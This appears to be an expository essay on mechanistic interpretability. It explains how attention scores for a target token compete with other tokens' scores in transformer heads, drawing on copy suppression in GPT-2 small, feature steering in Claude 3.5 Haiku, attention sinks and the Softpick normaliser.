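The two Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the correct name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge. In 2023, *Copy Suppression* gave a more general account of head 10.7. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and reduces its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

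The researchers first tested this on the head's weights. They used the output layer's direction for each word as the query, and the first feed-forward block's output for every word in the vocabulary as the keys. For 95.72% of words, the word's own key scored highest. This test compares each target with every possible competitor under the same query, so adding the same amount to every score cannot change the result. However, it leaves out context and position.

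They then used the difference between the two scores to study why the head attends to "Mary" rather than "John". The largest contributions to this difference came from Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 on the query side and the first feed-forward block on the key side. When they replaced the Name Movers' input to the head with its value from prompts about unrelated names, the weight on "Mary" exceeded the weight on "John" by an average of only 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. The preference for "Mary" therefore depends almost entirely on the Name Movers having already predicted "Mary".

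A difference of zero doesn't show which name's score moved, since both names could have a weight of 0.3 or of 0.01. A separate experiment gives better evidence that the target's score changed. The researchers added increasing amounts of head 9.9's output to the query's input alone, and the attention to "Mary" rose. It also rose when they added only the part of that output along Mary's direction in the output layer. Adding more of a word's direction should mainly raise the score of the key that matches it, although a query edit can change every score in the row.

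The explanation of the whole attention row is less complete. To measure how much of the head's behaviour they had explained, the researchers kept only the contributions of the 5% of source tokens that the model predicted most strongly, and replaced the others with averages. This preserved 95.2% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, or 76.9% when they also restricted the output to lowering the attended word's logit. But the tokens they kept still had their original attention weights, so the test shows which tokens matter, but not why they received those weights.

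A stricter version of the test recomputed each token's score using only the part of the residual stream along that token's own output direction, and preserved 25% of the effect. Including similar words, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and fitting a scale and a constant for every word in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. Errors in competing scores probably explain some of the gap between this test and the easier one, because softmax gives accurate weights only if the whole row of scores is about right, and the easier test did not recompute the row.

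The same head complicates experiments on other heads. When the researchers removed the three Name Movers, later heads made up for most of the loss, consistent with Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of this compensation. With no prediction of "Mary" to match, they attended less to that token and stopped lowering its logit. Other heads, called Backup Name Movers, attended more to "Mary" because the Name Movers' output normally reduces the backup heads' attention to it.

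Copy suppression also occurs in other models. In GPT-2 Medium, the test on the weights identified two of the three heads that most strongly reduce the model's prediction of the correct name. Weaker examples appear in Pythia models, which differ from GPT-2 in their training and output layers.

### Steering the right option and its rivals

In 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to editing one side at a time in experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used feature pairs to find out why heads attend to particular tokens, then changed some of those features and observed the result.

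In one prompt, the model has to say in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776 as option A, 1945 as option B and 1865 as option C. The heads that carry the answer attend to B because its tokens have "correct answer" features on the key side. These features match a constant bias in the query and also query features that are active when the model has to pick an option. Kamath and colleagues tested this on the key side by reducing the "correct answer" features on B, either alone or while adding them to A or to C. The model's answer changed with these interventions, which they take as confirmation of the mechanism.

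The first test changes the target's score, and the other two change the scores of the target and one competitor together. To see what each test measures, consider a toy example where the feature adds 3 to an option's score and every option would otherwise have a score of 0.

| Edit | Scores (B, A, C) | Weight on B | Weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 0, 0 | 0.909 | 0.045 |
| Remove from B | 0, 0, 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
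| Remove from B, add to A | 0, 3, 0 | 0.045 | 0.909 |
| Add to A only | 3, 3, 0 | 0.488 | 0.488 |

Only the last row isolates competition, and it is not among the three tests. It would test whether a wrong option can draw attention away from the right one while the right one keeps its own feature. Each edit also covers a span of tokens, from the content of one option to the start of the content of the next, so the "target" is a group of tokens.

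Kamath and colleagues used the "Aunt Sally" prompt to test the effect of changing only the target's score. In the 3% to 10% of heads that contributed most to carrying "Sally" to the final word, they removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from the key of "Sally" and left the values unchanged. The model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The edit changed only one token's score in each row, so the competitors gained weight only because Sally's score fell.

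They suspect they needed so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending to "Sally". When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not steering, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads. Without freezing, a researcher experimenting on a single head could see a large change in attention but almost no change in the answer, and wrongly conclude that the competition in that head doesn't matter.

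In the banana prompt, the model has to say whether a banana is yellow. At the word "yellow", one group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another group attends to it when the colour doesn't. Kamath and colleagues reduced a "yellow" feature and increased a "red" feature in the queries of both groups. The first group then attended to "banana" less, the second group attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" at moderate steering strengths.

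The drop in attention to "banana" probably comes from a change in its own score, because the yellow and red features act on that score through their pairs with banana features. But the new query also changed the scores of every other word before "yellow", and we can't tell by how much from the attention paid to "banana". A researcher could test this by putting only the new score for "banana" into the old row of scores and seeing how much of the drop remains.

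The edits give different kinds of evidence:

| Prompt | What the researchers edited | Scores that can change | What it shows about the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | Keys of B, alone or with A or C | B's; B's and one rival's | No test of a rival alone |
| Aunt Sally | Key of "Sally" | Sally's | Effect of the target's side |
| Banana | Query at "yellow" | All | Both sides mixed |

Kamath and colleagues present most of these results as figures for individual prompts, which show that the mechanisms exist in this model but not how common they are.

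### The first token as a competitor

In many heads, the strongest competitor is the first token, the attention sink. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a head in GPT-2 small that puts most of its attention on the first token when one small part of the query is removed.

Their method rewrites each of the model's weight matrices as the product of two sparse matrices. This divides each weight matrix into units that read a few entries of the input and write to a few entries of the output. Attention scores then split into terms for pairs of query and key units, as they do for pairs of features. Each term is the product of the two units' activations and a coefficient that depends only on the weights. The search for an example had three steps.

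1. For each of the 144 heads, they took the 16 query units and 16 key units with the largest weights and computed the coefficients of all 256 pairs.
2. They ran the five strongest pairs from every head on three short prompts, which made 2,160 tests.
3. They picked the clearest response, in head 9.3 on the prompt "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked". The query unit in that pair is number 266.

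The rebuilt matrices gave almost the same attention pattern as the originals, with an average KL divergence of 0.04. The pair lowered the score of "When" and raised the scores of most later words. When Yan and colleagues removed query unit 266, attention moved sharply to "When". The average KL divergence from the intact pattern was 2.496, and the largest change in any single weight was 0.775.

Rounding or a small shift in scores could not produce a change nearly that large. For a weight to change by 0.775, its log-odds must change by at least 4.1. This minimum applies when the weight goes from 0.11 to 0.89, and most other starting points require a larger change in log-odds.

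Yan and colleagues describe the unit as suppressing "When" and supporting later words. Softmax can't fully distinguish these two effects. Suppose a unit adds 2 to the scores of the target and the rival in the toy row and subtracts 2 from the first token's score. Removing it changes the row from (2, 1, 0) to (0, −1, 2). The target's weight falls from 0.665 to 0.114, and the first token's weight rises from 0.090 to 0.844. Raising only the first token's score by 4 would give exactly the same weights. The fall of 2.735 in the target's log-odds therefore splits in very different ways:

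| Reference | Target's part | Competitors' part |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −2 | −0.735 |
| The rival | 0 | −2.735 |
| First token | −4 | +1.265 |

The target's score did not change relative to another content word's, and the target lost its attention to the first token. Relative to the first token's score, the target's score fell sharply. The other content word is the more useful reference for explaining why the head stopped attending to one particular later word, because every later word lost out to the first token in the same way. In the real head, the unit did not support all later words equally, so part of the effect was a change in the competition among them.

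The average contribution of the pair, +4.26 over all valid positions, says little by itself, because only the differences between positions affect attention.

The example is the best of 2,160 tests on one head and one prompt, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. They also removed the unit instead of setting it to its average value. If the unit is active on most text, removing it takes away a constant bias against the first token, so the result may not mean that the unit responds to anything in this sentence. Replacing its activation with an average from other prompts would separate the two possibilities. The example does show that in GPT-2 small the query can control the first token's share of attention, in addition to the signals at the first token that Franco and Crovella found.

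### When the normaliser barely moves

Gibson (2025) argues in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* that, for some heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the competing scores vary so little that a researcher can ignore them. These heads spread their attention over a long stretch of text, and the pattern depends little on which words are in it.

Gibson splits each score into a part for the source token's position and a part for its content. The weight on token i is then

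p_i = pos_i × content_i / D, where D = Σ_j pos_j × content_j.

Here pos_i is the weight that token i would get from its position alone, so the pos_i values sum to one, and content_i is the exponential of the content part of its score. D is the normaliser after the positional part has been divided out. Gibson's split of the keys is an approximation, which typically moved about 5% of the attention to different tokens.

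If the words of a text were independent draws from one distribution, D would be an average of random numbers, with variance proportional to Σ pos_i². Suppose the standard deviation of content_i equals its mean. The standard deviation of D is then 4.5% of its mean for a head that spreads its positional weight evenly over 500 tokens, and 45% for a head that spreads it over 5. A 4.5% change in D changes the logarithm of every weight by about 0.045, which is negligible next to a change of 1 in a token's own score.

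Words in real text aren't drawn independently, so Gibson measured D directly in six heads with broad attention. Gibson always used "the" as the receiving word, because D depends on the query. D was moderately stable along each text, and for most of the heads it was also similar across 1,000 web texts. It varied most in heads 0, 6 and 8, which favour common words such as "the" and "of" to varying degrees, so D in these heads depends on how many of those words a text contains. Computer code was an outlier for heads 6 and 8, and a Java text gave a clearly different value in head 2.

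Treating D as a constant turns the heads' combined output into a weighted sum over the surrounding words. Gibson took the values of D from one ordinary text and used the model's weights to find neurons that respond to the kind of surrounding text. One neuron responds in one direction to "colour", "Labour" and "BBC" and in the other to "color", "mom" and "Texas". Finding such neurons is reasonable evidence that treating D as a constant is accurate enough for this purpose.

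A stable normaliser justifies ignoring the competitors only under fairly strict conditions:

- **The query stays the same.** Gibson held the receiving word and its position fixed. An intervention that changes the query can move every score at once.
- **No token has much weight.** If the target already has a large weight, its own score moves the normaliser.
- **The kind of text stays the same.** A value of D from news articles may be wrong for code.
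- **The intervention doesn't greatly raise a competing score.** If a competitor has a weight of 0.002, raising its score by 2 increases the normaliser by 1.3%, but raising it by 6 increases it by 80% and cuts every other weight by 45%.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook. Stability across ordinary texts shows how much the competition varies without intervention, but a patch or steering vector can push a single score far outside that range. The Name Movers and head 10.7 also fail the second condition, since they concentrate their attention on one or two words. Gibson tested only first-layer heads, whose queries depend only on the current word and its position. In later layers, the query also depends on the context, so the same head could have a different normaliser each time "the" occurs.

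### A denominator that counts tokens with no weight

In softmax, every competitor that enlarges the denominator also receives some weight. Softpick, an alternative to softmax, breaks this link. Ignoring a rescaling for numerical stability, it gives token i the weight

max(exp(s_i) − 1, 0) / Σ_j |exp(s_j) − 1|.

In Softpick, a token with a negative score gets no weight but still makes the denominator larger. The weights in a row therefore need not sum to one, and adding the same constant to every score changes them. For example, the row (2, 1, 0) gives the target a weight of 0.788, but subtracting 1.5 from every score lowers it to 0.357 and leaves the other two tokens with no weight. Because a score of zero has a fixed meaning, the problem of choosing a reference score does not arise in the same way as in softmax.

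Sood, Singh and Bansal (2026), in *Underscoring the Problem*, tested what negative scores contribute in a Softpick model with 340 million parameters. The model had to repeat a number hidden in about 1,024 tokens of filler text, and it succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. When they dropped the negative scores from the denominator without retraining, it never succeeded, and scaling the output back to its original size did not help. Keeping 10% of the negative part also gave 0% success, while keeping 30% gave 100%.

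Sood and colleagues found that the altered model attended strongly to the wrong tokens. Within a single row, a smaller denominator multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so it cannot change which token ranks highest. The wrong tokens probably gained influence because the factor differs from row to row and is largest where the positive scores are weakest. Later layers then computed new scores from the distorted output. The experiment shows that tokens with no weight can matter a great deal in Softpick. However, it changed every row in the model at once and did not test how a softmax head divides its attention between a target and its competitors.
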